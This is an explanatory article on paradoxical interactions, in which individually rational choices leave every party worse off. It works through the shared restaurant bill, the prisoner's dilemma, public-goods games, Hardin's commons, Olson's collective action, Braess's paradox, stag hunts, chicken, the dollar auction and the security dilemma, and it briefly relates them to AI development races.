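# Paradoxical interactions: how individually rational choices produce collectively irrational outcomes, and whether this explains AI races

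## What a paradoxical interaction is

A paradoxical interaction is a situation in which each party makes the choice that is best for it, but the choices together leave all of them worse off than they could have been. Economists, political scientists and philosophers study such situations with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Examples include fishing fleets that deplete the waters they depend on, and states that arm against each other at great expense and end up no safer. AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems*, a chapter of an online textbook, applies the idea to artificial intelligence, noting that agents acting rationally and in their own interest can still produce outcomes that none of them wants. Writers on AI are most concerned with the AI race, in which developers or states give up some safety to work faster because a rival may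 get there first.

### The shared bill

Six people at a restaurant agree, before ordering, to split the bill equally. The menu has a cheap dish, which costs 10 and is worth 15 to each diner, and an expensive one, which costs 30 and is worth 24. Someone eating alone would order the cheap dish, gaining 5 rather than losing 6.

When the six diners split the bill equally, the expensive dish still adds 9 in enjoyment (24 instead of 15) and 20 to the bill, but whoever orders it pays only a sixth of that 20, about 3.3. She gains about 5.7, and the other five pay the remaining 16.7 between them. Each diner has the same incentive, so all six order the expensive dish. The bill comes to 180, and each pays 30 for a meal worth 24, a loss of 6. If they had all ordered the cheap dish, each would have gained 5.

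The payoff table below shows how one diner's result depends on what she and the other five order. A payoff is a number that represents how highly a party ranks an outcome, and that ranking is the party's preference.

| She orders | The other five order cheap | The other five order dear |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | R = 5 | S = −11.7 |
| Dear | T = 10.7 | P = −6 |

In game theory terms, ordering a cheap meal is cooperating and ordering an expensive one is defecting. R is the payoff when everyone cooperates, P when everyone defects, T for defecting alone, and S for cooperating alone. A game with the ranking in this table, T > R > P > S, is a prisoner's dilemma, and the shared bill is a version with many players.

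In both columns, the expensive dish leaves the diner 5.7 better off than the cheap one, so it is a dominant option, meaning one that is better for the chooser whatever the others do. The outcome in which all six order the expensive dish is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A diner who switched to the cheap dish would go from −6 to −11.7. But the outcome is Pareto-inferior, which means that some other available outcome is better for at least one party and worse for none. In this case, all six would do better if all six ordered the cheap dish. A Nash equilibrium can be Pareto-inferior, and AI Safety Book uses this fact to explain why an AI race might continue even if all the racers agree that it is dangerous.

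A selfish order doesn't always make everyone worse off. If one diner orders the expensive dish and the rest order the cheap one, she gets 10.7 and the others drop from 5 to 1.7, which is unfair to them but good for her. If three order the expensive dish, even they get only 4, less than the 5 they would have had if everyone had ordered the cheap one. With only two diners, each would pay 10 of the extra 20 for an expensive dish, more than the 9 it adds in enjoyment, so both would order the cheap one. At these prices, the trap arises only with three or more diners, and it doesn't depend on their characters.

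### Three conditions

An interaction is paradoxical if it meets three conditions:

1. What each party gets depends on what the others choose as well as on its own choice.
2. Each party's choice is individually rational: it is the best one by that party's own preferences and beliefs, given what it expects the others to do.
3. Every party ranks the joint result below another result that they could have produced together. Such a result is collectively irrational.

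The dependence in the first condition is ordinary. A reviewer in the London Review of Books (1991) illustrates it with the M25, London's orbital motorway, whose benefit to each driver depends on how many others use it.

The conditions do not require a dominant option. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site, gives moving everyone to a better social media platform as an example of hard coordination. Each user's best choice is to stay while the others stay and to leave if they leave. Staying is therefore not dominant, but as long as nobody expects the others to move, they all remain on a platform they like less. The conditions also do not strictly require a Nash equilibrium, because a party may be wrong about what the others will do. When everyone's expectations are correct, though, individually rational choices form a Nash equilibrium.

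This definition uses "rational" in a weak sense. Jon Elster, a social theorist who wrote a good deal about these predicaments, separates a thin theory of rationality from a broad one, an important distinction in Mongin's (1991) review of his essays. On the thin theory, a person is rational if her beliefs and desires are consistent and her action serves them best. The broad theory requires more, for instance that her beliefs fit the evidence. The second condition requires only thin rationality, so the diners need not be wise or have good aims.

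The diners need not be selfish either. If each diner were a parent ordering for a child and paying from the child's savings, the same payoff table would apply, though each of the six would care only about somebody else. Concern for the rest of the group would change the table. A diner who cared about the others' money as much as her own would count the full 20 against the expensive dish and order the cheap one.

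The result is a paradox only in the sense that it is surprising. Most people expect a group to do at least tolerably well when each member does what is best for himself. Ordering the expensive meal is best for each diner if the other five orders stay the same, but all six are worse off if everyone orders it than if no one does. These claims don't contradict each other because they compare different outcomes. Each expensive order gains the person who places it 5.7 and costs the others 16.7 in total, a net loss of 11 to the group. Six such orders lose 66, or 11 per diner, which takes each from 5 to −6. Economists call the 16.7 an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the choice.

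Real diners do something like this. Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe, in *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill* (2004), invited strangers in groups of six to a restaurant near the Technion, an Israeli university, and had them write down their orders in silence. Diners who split the bill ordered food worth 50.9 shekels on average, compared with 37.3 for those who paid for their own meals. Before hearing how they would pay, 24 of the diners said which arrangement they preferred, and 19 chose to pay individually.

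This is good evidence that splitting the bill changes what people order, but weaker evidence of collective irrationality in the strict sense. Five of the 24 preferred to split, and all 24 were judging a payment rule, not the meals that resulted from it. Gneezy and colleagues also ran a laboratory version in which students chose how many units to buy. With the cost split six ways, a student who cared only about her own earnings would buy 5 units. If all six did so, each would earn nothing, whereas each would earn 14 if all bought 3. The students bought 3.4 on average, only slightly more than the 3.2 bought by those who paid their own costs. The researchers leave open the possibilities that the students cared about each other's earnings or that the unfamiliar task confused them. Either way, monetary payoffs alone don't establish what people prefer.

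### What the definition leaves out

Many bad collective outcomes fail one of the conditions. For example, a crowd that panics at a false alarm and crushes people at the exit may end in disaster for everyone, but if its members have stopped thinking, none of them is choosing what is best by their own standards. Calmer or better-informed people would be the remedy. That wouldn't help at the shared table, where everyone is already calm and has calculated correctly.

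Disagreement about the facts is also different from a paradoxical interaction. Suppose some villagers refuse to pay for raising a dyke because they believe it is sound, and the river then overflows it. Everyone regrets the refusal afterwards, but at the time the refusers did not rank "no work on the dyke" below "everyone pays", so the third condition was not met. A convincing survey of the dyke might have changed their minds. The diners, by contrast, all agree from the start that six cheap meals would be better than six expensive ones.

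The third condition can never hold in a contest where one side's loss is the other's gain. Two heirs may quarrel over how to divide a fixed sum, but if they share out all of it, no division is worse for both than another. They enter a paradoxical interaction only when the quarrel uses up part of the inheritance, for example in lawyers' fees.

A paradoxical interaction is most easily confused with harm to outsiders. In another version of the restaurant experiment, the experimenters paid for everything, and the average order rose to 82.3 shekels. That was wasteful, but the diners had no reason to regret it. Likewise, if a stranger pays the whole bill for the six diners above, each gets 24 from the expensive dish and 15 from the cheap one. All six are happy with the expensive dish, so the outcome is not collectively irrational for them.

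The verdict can change if the stranger, who is paying 180, also counts as one of the parties. He could offer each diner 10 in cash to order the cheap dish, which would cost him 120 (60 for the food and 60 in cash) and give each diner 25 instead of 24. All seven would be better off, so if such an offer was possible, the free feast was collectively irrational. The orders are the same in both descriptions, which differ only in whose interests count.

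A paradoxical interaction can also benefit people outside it. Two petrol stations on the same road that keep undercutting each other may both end up with less profit than if they had held their prices. That is a paradoxical interaction between the stations, but their customers benefit from the lower prices. If the stations escaped it by agreeing on a high price, they would do so at the drivers' expense, and most countries would prosecute them. An outcome is therefore collectively irrational for a particular set of parties, whether or not it is bad for the world, so anyone who uses the term has to say who those parties are.

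### Two ways into the same result

In the diners' case, everybody can see the loss coming. Elster calls such cases suboptimality. He distinguishes them from counterfinality, in which the parties do not foresee the loss because each acts on a belief that could be true of any one of them but not of all. *Elster, Marx and Methodology* (1989), a critical study of his work, calls the actors in counterfinality "parametric" because they take what the others do as fixed, and it describes their result as unintended. It calls the actors in suboptimality "strategic" because they take account of each other's reasoning, and it describes their result as intended. "Foreseen" would be more accurate, since no diner sets out to lose 6.

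Diners sharing a bill can all end up ordering the expensive dish through either counterfinality or suboptimality. In counterfinality, each diner believes that the other five will order the cheap dish. She orders the expensive one and expects a payoff of 10.7, but gets −6 because all six held this belief and only one of them could have been right. In suboptimality, each diner expects the other five to order the expensive dish. She orders it too, because the cheap dish would leave her with −11.7, and gets the −6 she expected.

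Elster relies on this likeness. He argues that the two are in many cases identical in overt behaviour, and he treats both as social contradictions, a term he takes from the Marxist tradition. The 1989 article rightly finds this unconvincing, because on Elster's own account a contradiction lies in how people conceive their situation, so behaviour alone cannot show that there is one. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing Elster in the London Review of Books, also holds that contradiction belongs to thought, including the thought in people's projects, and that a mere conflict of interests between two groups is not a contradiction. Six diners who each expect to be the only one ordering an expensive meal have beliefs that contradict each other, but diners who foresee everything also lose, even though none of their beliefs is false.

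The difference between counterfinality and suboptimality matters to anyone who wants to prevent the result. Farmers produce a glut and a low price when they all plant more of a crop because last year's price was high, each assuming that the others will plant as before. Publishing everyone's planting plans in time could prevent this. Information doesn't help with suboptimality, because the parties already have it. When one option is dominant, correcting the beliefs behind counterfinality only turns it into suboptimality. For example, the diner who learns what the others are ordering still orders the expensive dish.

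Counterfinality in the strict sense requires that the actors end up worse off than they began, whereas a paradoxical interaction requires only that they end up worse off than they could have been. A group that goes from 0 to 3 when it could have reached 5 therefore still meets the third condition for a paradoxical interaction.

Elster traces the wider idea, that actions can interfere with each other and bring about something unintended, through Adam Ferguson, Adam Smith, Hegel and Marx. The unintended result can also be good, as with Smith's "invisible hand". *Formal Theory in Social Science* (1980), a response to Elster's book *Logic and Society*, welcomes his account of "self-frustrating predicaments of action" but suggests that it may apply only to atomistic societies, in which people decide separately and owe each other little. The restaurant experiment fits that description closely,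 because the diners were strangers and the rules forbade them to talk.

### Names for the idea

The phrase "paradoxical interactions" has no established literature, and web searches, including forum posts, turn up no originator. Social scientists usually use the terms "social dilemma" and "collective action problem", and the second is also the title of the textbook chapter on AI safety. "Social trap" is also common. LessWrong discusses the subject under "coordination" and "cooperation".

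People who write about technology online often use the term "multipolar trap" instead, or "Moloch", after the biblical god to whom parents sacrificed their children. Velobot Wiki's *Multipolar Traps ("Moloch")*, an anonymous guide of little authority, lists four features of such a trap. Each actor gains in the short term from a harmful move, everyone is worse off if many make it, anyone who holds back alone suffers for it, and the situation repeats until the bad behaviour becomes normal. The shared bill has the first three features but doesn't have to repeat. Six strangers who split a bill once and never meet again are in a paradoxical interaction, but by this list they are not in a multipolar trap.

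## The prisoner's dilemma and its many-player forms

The shared bill is a prisoner's dilemma with six players. The original game has two, and its name comes from a story about two suspects. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Tanya and Cinque are in separate cells after a bank robbery, and a prosecutor offers both the same terms. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on firearms charges, which carry token sentences. Each cares much more about staying out of prison than about what happens to the other, and must choose without knowing the other's choice.

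Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting. The table shows the payoffs, with Tanya's first in each cell.

| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanya stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Tanya confesses | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so T > R > P > S. For a single round, only the order of the four numbers matters.

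If Cinque stays silent, Tanya gets 3 by staying silent and 5 by confessing. If he confesses, she gets 0 by staying silent and 1 by confessing. Confessing is better for her either way, so it is her dominant option, and since the game is symmetrical, it is also his. Both confess and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent. Joint confession is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is also the only one of the four outcomes that both prisoners would agree to exchange for another.

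For this argument to work, Tanya needs to know her own payoffs, but she doesn't need to know Cinque's or believe that he is rational. Exchanging promises to cooperate wouldn't help, because even if she were certain that Cinque would keep his, she would get 5 by breaking hers and only 3 by keeping it. Some philosophers deny that two rational players would defect, but dominance is the standard argument that they would.

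Ordinary trade can have the same structure. In the encyclopedia's other example, Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each would prefer the other's colour. Each can hand over their cap or keep it. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, ending up with both caps is worth 4, swapping is worth 3, not swapping is worth 1, and ending up with no cap is worth 0. Keeping the cap is dominant, so without some way of enforcing the exchange, both end up with the colour they like less.

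### Origin and conditions

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering the game. They worked at the RAND Corporation, which recruited academics after the Second World War to think about military strategy. They ran the first experiment with the game in January 1950, according to EconPort's *The Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two of their colleagues played a hundred rounds and did not settle on the Nash equilibrium of constant defection. The mathematician Albert Tucker then made up the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. The name first appeared in print in 1957, in a book by Luce and Raiffa.

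John Nash's 1950 doctoral thesis includes a game with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma, as one of six examples and without special emphasis. Howard Raiffa, who studied the game at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, thought economists had probably known long before 1950 that dominant choices could lead to a Pareto-inferior result.

When the same two people play many rounds, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that the players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. The payoffs above meet this condition, since 2R is 6 and T + S is 5. If Tanya defects only in odd rounds and Cinque only in even ones, each averages 2.5 per round, less than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. If T were 7, taking turns would give each of them an average of 3.5, and always cooperating would no longer be the best they could do together.

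The two players don't need to have the same payoffs, and nobody needs to compare one player's gains with the other's. Both can end up defecting even if defection is the dominant option for only one of them. Suppose that Cinque is loyal and gets only 2 from betraying a silent Tanya, so he would rather stay silent if she does. Tanya's payoffs are the same as before, so she confesses. If Cinque knows her payoffs and knows that she is rational, he expects her to confess and does so too, because 1 is better than 0. The encyclopedia calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma.

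### The public-goods game

Economists and psychologists often study the many-player dilemma with a public-goods game. In one version, four players hold 20 tokens each and decide how many to put in a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the contents of the pot by 1.6 and divides the result equally among all four, including those who put nothing in. A player's payoff is therefore

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

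If everyone contributes everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player gets 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If one player free-rides, keeping her tokens while the other three contribute all of theirs, she ends up with 44, which is her own 20 plus a quarter of the 96 in the pot.

| She contributes | The other three contribute everything | The other three contribute nothing |
|---|---|---|
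| 20 | R = 32 | S = 8 |
| 0 | T = 44 | P = 20 |

For each token a player contributes, she gets back 0.4, so she loses 0.6 whatever the others do. The group as a whole gets 1.6, a net gain of 0.6.

In general, let r be the amount that each of n players receives for every token in the pot. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between 1/n and 1. If r is above 1, a contributor gets back more than she gave, so even a selfish player contributes. If r is below 1/n, the whole group gets back less than the contributor gave, so everyone is better off keeping their tokens. With four players the range is 0.25 to 1, and this example has r = 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy requires a multiplier above 2, which would exclude the example. That looks like a mistake, since everyone does better under full contribution than under none whenever the multiplier is above 1.

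Cooperation can benefit a group that doesn't include everyone. If three of the four players contribute all their tokens, each of the three gets 24, which is more than the 20 they would get if nobody contributed. The fourth player gets 44. If only two contribute, they get 16 each, less than if they had kept their tokens. Three players who could make a binding agreement to contribute would therefore have reason to do so, despite the free-rider. Without such an agreement, each of the three could raise her payoff from 24 to 36 by dropping out.

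### Hardin's commons

Some collective problems require people to hold back rather than contribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* calls these constraint cases and distinguishes them from contribution cases, like the public-goods game. Pollution is a constraint case because the harm comes from many people acting without restraint. The most famous example is the overgrazed pasture in *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which the ecologist Garrett Hardin took from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd.

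Hardin imagines a pasture open to all, with as many cattle on it as it can support. A herdsman considers adding one more. He will get all the proceeds from selling the animal, which Hardin puts at nearly +1. The extra grazing damages the pasture, but all the herdsmen share that loss, so his share is only a fraction of −1. He adds the animal, and then another. Everybody else does the same, and Hardin concludes that free use of the commons ruins them all.

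A tragedy requires the damage to exceed the gain. With these numbers the group breaks even, because an animal is worth 1 to its owner and does damage of 1 in total. Suppose instead that there are ten herdsmen and each additional animal does damage of 3. Its owner gains 1 and bears 0.3 of the damage, so he comes out 0.7 ahead, while the other nine lose 2.7 in total. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 and loses 3. This meets the same condition as in the public-goods game, because a herdsman who holds back gives up 1 and saves each of the ten 0.3, which lies between 1/10 and 1.

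Hardin also overstates the result when he writes that the system compels each man to increase his herd "without limit". A selfish herdsman stops when his share of the damage from another animal equals his gain from it. With ten herdsmen, this happens when the total damage from another animal is ten times his gain. The pasture may well be ruined by then, but when he stops depends on how many people share the pasture and how fast the damage grows.

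The best outcome also differs from that of the public-goods game, where each additional contribution makes the group richer. The herdsmen do best with a moderate number of cattle, so cooperation means stopping at that number. A rule that kept all cattle off would waste the pasture.

Hardin applied the same reasoning to pollution, where people put something into a commons instead of taking something out. A factory owner's share of the harm from his waste is smaller than the cost of cleaning it. The pasture was a short illustration in an argument for coercive limits on having children, but it has had far more influence than the rest of the article.

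Hardin offered some evidence in a later article, Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Satellite photographs from 1974 showed a dark patch of 390 square miles in northern Africa, which was a fenced private ranch with plenty of grass. The land around it was bare and open to nomads and their herds. The contrast fits his argument, but the ranch's owners also rotated their herds so that each section lay fallow for four years, and a drought had hit the region. The article also narrows his claim to "unmanaged" commons. Hardin writes that some old English pastures survived because custom limited each herdsman to a fixed number of animals.

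### Olson and the size of the group

Before the economist Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965, many social scientists assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. His dictionary article *collective action* (Olson, 2008) restates the book's argument with the example of farmers who would all gain from an import tariff. A farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to decide whether it passes. A rational and self-interested farmer therefore doesn't pay.

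Group size determines how much of the benefit goes to the person who acts. If all members are identical, each gets a tenth of what her effort produces in a group of ten, but only a millionth in a group of a million. Members of a small group also notice what each of the others does, which gives them a reason to bargain. In a very large group, nobody notices whether one person contributes, so a member can't bargain by offering or withholding her contribution. Olson calls such groups latent. He points out that no major country has an organisation that most of its consumers belong to, although consumers share an interest in lower prices, and that the unemployed are not organised anywhere. These examples are suggestive, but people may also fail to organise because they disagree about what they want.

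Olson makes an exception for groups in which one member gains enough to provide the good alone. Lecture notes from UC San Diego use the standard term for these, "privileged groups". Suppose that a lobbying campaign costs 30 and is worth 100 to an industry. If ten firms benefit equally, each gets 10, and none will pay 30 for that. But if one large firm gets 40 of the 100, it can pay the whole cost and still gain 10. The nine small firms then share the other 60 without paying, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small". He finds the same pattern in military alliances, where the larger members carry a disproportionate share of the burden.

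Even a privileged group usually gets too little of the good. Suppose that a second campaign would also cost 30 but bring the industry only 50, of which the large firm would get 20. The large firm pays for the first campaign out of self-interest, but it won't pay for the second, and neither will any small firm, whose gain would be about 3.3. Yet all ten firms would profit from the second campaign if the large firm paid 12 and each small firm paid 2.

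Olson's argument about numbers is strongest when members have to divide a fixed benefit, as firms divide a subsidy. But with many goods, such as clean air, one person's enjoyment doesn't leave less for the others, so a contribution may be worth as much to the contributor in a city of a million as in a village. In the public-goods game, r would then stay at 0.4 as n grows. The incentive to free-ride would be the same in a large group as in a small one, but the large group would lose more by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a related argument by Brennan and Brooks that if each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before, the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of people who already contribute and doesn't depend on group size.

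### Braess's paradox

A new road can make every driver's journey longer, even if the number of drivers stays the same. In *The Braess Paradox* (2020), Nagurney and Nagurney credit the discovery to a 1968 paper by Dietrich Braess and stress that the effect occurs only when drivers choose their routes independently. The usual example comes from Easley and Kleinberg's textbook chapter *Modeling Network Traffic Using Game Theory* (2012).

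Every morning, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End, through either town A or town B. On each of the narrow roads, Start–A and B–End, driving takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of drivers on that road. The wide roads, A–End and Start–B, always take 45 minutes each. If 2,000 drivers take each route, everyone needs 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. This is a Nash equilibrium, since a driver who changed routes would need 65.01 minutes.

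Now the city builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try Start–A–B–End uses both narrow roads and arrives after 40.01 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow roads fill up. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes 40 minutes, while a wide one takes 45, so every driver prefers the narrow road on both halves of the journey. All of them end up on the new route, which takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85. The journey now takes everyone 15 minutes longer than it did before the link was built, and closing the link would reverse this.

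Tittel's *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem* gives the proofs for this example and mentions a possible real case. New York City closed 42nd Street for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic seemed to flow better than usual. But Earth Day fell on a Sunday that year, and one day of unusual traffic can't show that the closure was the cause.

*Games with Rational and Herding Players* (Vyas, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a population in which some drivers choose the best route and the rest follow the majority. In its road example, the paradox arises under a wider range of conditions than when every driver is rational. But if someone can steer the drivers who follow the majority, a new link can make traffic more efficient.

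### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists measure how much a group loses through uncoordinated choices with a ratio called the price of anarchy. It is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible if someone directed everyone's choices. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed it in 1999 as the "coordination ratio", to study internet traffic (*Worst-case Equilibria*, 2009). A ratio of 1 means that the group loses nothing through selfish choices.

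Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy on a road network is at most 4/3 if each road's delay is a fixed time plus a constant times its number of drivers, and no single driver makes a noticeable difference. Under these conditions, selfish drivers spend at most a third more total time on the road than they would if their routes were assigned to minimize that total.

The Braess example satisfies this bound. With the link open, a traffic controller would do slightly better than the even split by sending 500 drivers over the link and 1,750 along each of the old routes. The 500 drivers would take 45 minutes and the others 67.5, for an average of about 64.7 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/64.7, or about 1.24, which is below 1.33.

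Another of Tittel's examples reaches the bound exactly. A thousand drivers can take a bypass, which always takes 60 minutes, or a short road, which takes 60 minutes if they all use it and proportionally less if fewer do. Selfish drivers all take the short road, since it is never slower, and need 60 minutes. If half took the bypass, they would still need 60 minutes, but the others would need only 30. The average would be 45 minutes, so the selfish choice makes the average trip 60/45, or 4/3, times as long.

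Strictly speaking, this second example is not collectively irrational, because the drivers on the bypass gain nothing from the better arrangement. All the drivers would gain if they took turns on the bypass. The price of anarchy is based on everyone's combined costs, whereas collective irrationality requires each party to do worse, so a high price of anarchy doesn't prove that a group is in a paradoxical interaction.

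The bound of 4/3 also doesn't apply outside road networks. In the public-goods game, the ratio of the best total to the total under selfish play is 128/80, or 1.6, which is the multiplier. The multiplier can be anything up to the number of players, so a large enough group can miss out on almost all of the best possible total.

### Partial costs and dominant choices

In all these cases, as with the shared bill, people bear only part of the burden their choices create. On the roads, the imbalance grows with traffic. When 3,999 drivers already use the link, the next driver to join saves 5 minutes but adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the others' journeys, about 40 minutes in total.

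In most of these cases one option is also dominant, so each player would choose it whatever they expected the others to do. Olson's large firm is an exception, because it would keep its money if it expected someone else to pay for the campaign.

The roads are a partial exception. Before the city builds the link, neither route is dominant, because the better one is whichever has less traffic. Once the link is open, the new route is dominant, but only because there are too few drivers to make a narrow road slower than a wide one. With 5,000 drivers, if all the others used the link, a driver would do better on an old route, which would take 95 minutes instead of 100. In equilibrium, 4,000 drivers would use the link and 500 would use each old route. Every trip would take 90 minutes, compared with 70 if the link were closed. The drivers would still be in a paradoxical interaction, but each driver's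 best route would depend on what the others did.

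## Failures of trust, brinkmanship and bargaining

When neither party has a dominant option, each has to act on a guess about what the other will do, and reasonable guesses can lead to a collectively irrational result.

### The stag hunt

In a story from Rousseau, hunters surrounding a stag will catch it if they all stay at their posts. A hunter who leaves to chase a passing rabbit gets the rabbit, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, uses the story to explain why states that all want peace may still arm against each other. Each hunter's first choice is to share the stag, his second is to chase a rabbit while the others wait, his third is for everyone to chase rabbits, and his last is to wait while someone else leaves. The payoffs below fit this ranking for two hunters.

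| He | The other stays | The other chases a rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Chases a rabbit | T = 3 | P = 2 |

This is a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is best if the other defects. Both hunters staying at their posts is a Nash equilibrium, because a hunter who left alone would get 3 instead of 4. Both chasing rabbits is another, because a hunter who returned to his post alone would get 0 instead of 2. Both prefer the first equilibrium, but a hunter who expects the other to leave does best by leaving too.

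How sure must he be of the other before staying pays? Let p be the probability that the other stays. Staying is worth 4p on average, and chasing a rabbit is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Staying is better when p is above 2/3. In general, cooperation pays when

p > (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T)).

A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets p at 1/2, should chase the rabbit, which is worth 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for staying. Game theorists call joint rabbit-chasing the risk-dominant equilibrium because players reach it if each treats the other's choice as a coin toss. In a symmetric stag hunt, joint defection is risk-dominant whenever P − S is larger than R − T.

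Larger groups need more trust. If ten hunters lose the stag when any one of them deserts, and each is 95% likely to stay, the chance that the other nine all stay is only 63%. That is below the 2/3 these payoffs require, so a hunter should leave even though he has good reason to trust each of the others.

Jervis notes that a starving man may defect even if he likes venison and trusts the others, because he can't risk coming home with nothing. If S falls from 0 to −6, the required p rises from 2/3 to 8/9. Reducing the loss from being let down lowers the required p. Jervis's example is a 1970s plan to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. He expected the plan to make them more likely to stay, because they would no longer lose so much by being among the last to leave. He calls their situation a prisoner's dilemma, but he also assumes that each would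 stay if most of the others did, which makes it a stag hunt.

Talking may not be enough to keep both hunters in place, although Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, thinks that communication would easily solve a stag hunt and finds it far-fetched that two states would fail at it. With the payoffs above, a promise to stay proves little, because a hunter who means to chase a rabbit would make the same promise. He gets 3 instead of 2 if the other stays. Talking can still help, because a hunter who expects the other to believe him does best by keeping his word. But if either hunter doubts that their promises will be believed, he has a reason to leave.

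### Chicken

Two drivers speed towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face. Swerving counts as cooperating and driving on as defecting.

| She | The other swerves | The other drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Swerves | R = 3 | S = 2 |
| Drives on | T = 4 | P = 0 |

In this game, called chicken, each driver wants to defect by driving on if the other swerves, but joint defection is the worst result for both. There are two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other drives on. Neither is Pareto-inferior, but each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves, and if both expect the other to swerve, they crash.

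There is also an equilibrium in which both drivers choose at random. If each drives on with probability 1/3, neither can do better by changing their own odds. They then crash one time in nine and average 2.67 each, less than the 3 they would each get if both swerved.

A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve. The other driver now gets 2 if he swerves and 0 if he doesn't, so he swerves and she gets 4. This kind of commitment would gain her nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, where the other player defects anyway. Looking reckless works as well as being committed, because he also swerves if he thinks she is drunk or doesn't mind dying, whether or not he is right. Jervis lists such tactics, including "the rationality of irrationality" and pretending not to understand the situation. But both drivers can use them, and if each throws away the wheel in the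 hope of being first, both get 0.

Jervis notes that a dispute between states turns into a game of chicken when war becomes so costly that it is both sides' last choice. The cost makes them cautious, but it also lets either side extract concessions by seeming ready to risk war. A state can gain similar leverage by threatening to end cooperation that others value, as de Gaulle did when he won concessions from France's partners by threatening to break up the Common Market.

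### The dollar auction

Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) uses an auction to present a paradox of escalation. The auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) compares the game to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that bids rise in steps of 5 cents, and that Ann has bid 90 cents and Ben 95. If Ann stops, she loses 90 cents. If she bids a dollar and Ben stops, she breaks even. Ben would then lose 95 cents, so he bids $1.05, which would cut his loss to 5 cents if Ann stopped. Neither can now make a profit, but each new bid adds only 10 cents to what the bidder owes and may win a dollar, so it is worth making if the other has more than a one-in-ten chance of stopping. When the bids reach $2.95 and $3.00, they owe a total of $5.95 for a dollar. Both would have gained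 if Ann had bought the dollar for 5 cents and shared the profit with Ben.

Perfectly rational bidders who know each other's budgets would avoid this, as O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, proves for two players who can't collude or make threats. If each has $2.50, the first should open with 60 cents and the second should stay out. The reasoning runs backwards from the largest possible bid:

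1. Nobody can beat a bid of $2.50, and winning with it means a net loss of $1.50. A bidder who has already bid $1.55 would rather do that than quit and lose $1.55.
2. The first to bid $1.55 therefore wins, because the other knows that she would go all the way. Winning at $1.55 means a net loss of 55 cents, so a bidder who has already bid 60 cents would rather jump to $1.55 than quit.
3. An opening bid of 60 cents therefore wins too. The second player stays out, and the first gains 40 cents.

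Long bidding wars happen only when players look just a step or two ahead or don't know each other's limits. Each bid may be sensible on its own, but the bidder hasn't thought through the whole game.

### The security dilemma

Jervis applies these games to states that want only to keep what they have. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe, which he calls the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening law-abiding people, but a navy strong enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

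A British army memorandum from 1903 shows how planners saw this. W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built, and Russia would gain an offensive one if only it did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis observes that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

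The strength of the security dilemma depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. If defence is easier, a state can wait and see what its neighbour does, but if a surprise attack could destroy it, it has to react to the first sign of danger. The dilemma also depends on whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A fort can't be used to invade, for example, while heavy mobile guns are most useful to an army that plans to break through forts. If the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise each other by what they buy, get early warning when a neighbour prepares to attack, and agree to ban offensive weapons. Jervis writes that being able to see the difference comes close to abolishing the security dilemma, while an advantage for defence only eases it.

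Offensive and defensive weapons are often hard to tell apart. Anti-aircraft weapons look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. And if attack has a large enough advantage, even a peaceful state may buy offensive weapons because it can't afford to defend itself otherwise. Nobody can defend against nuclear weapons, but Jervis thinks the result is much the same as if defence had the advantage, because both sides can keep enough missiles to retaliate and neither gains by striking first.

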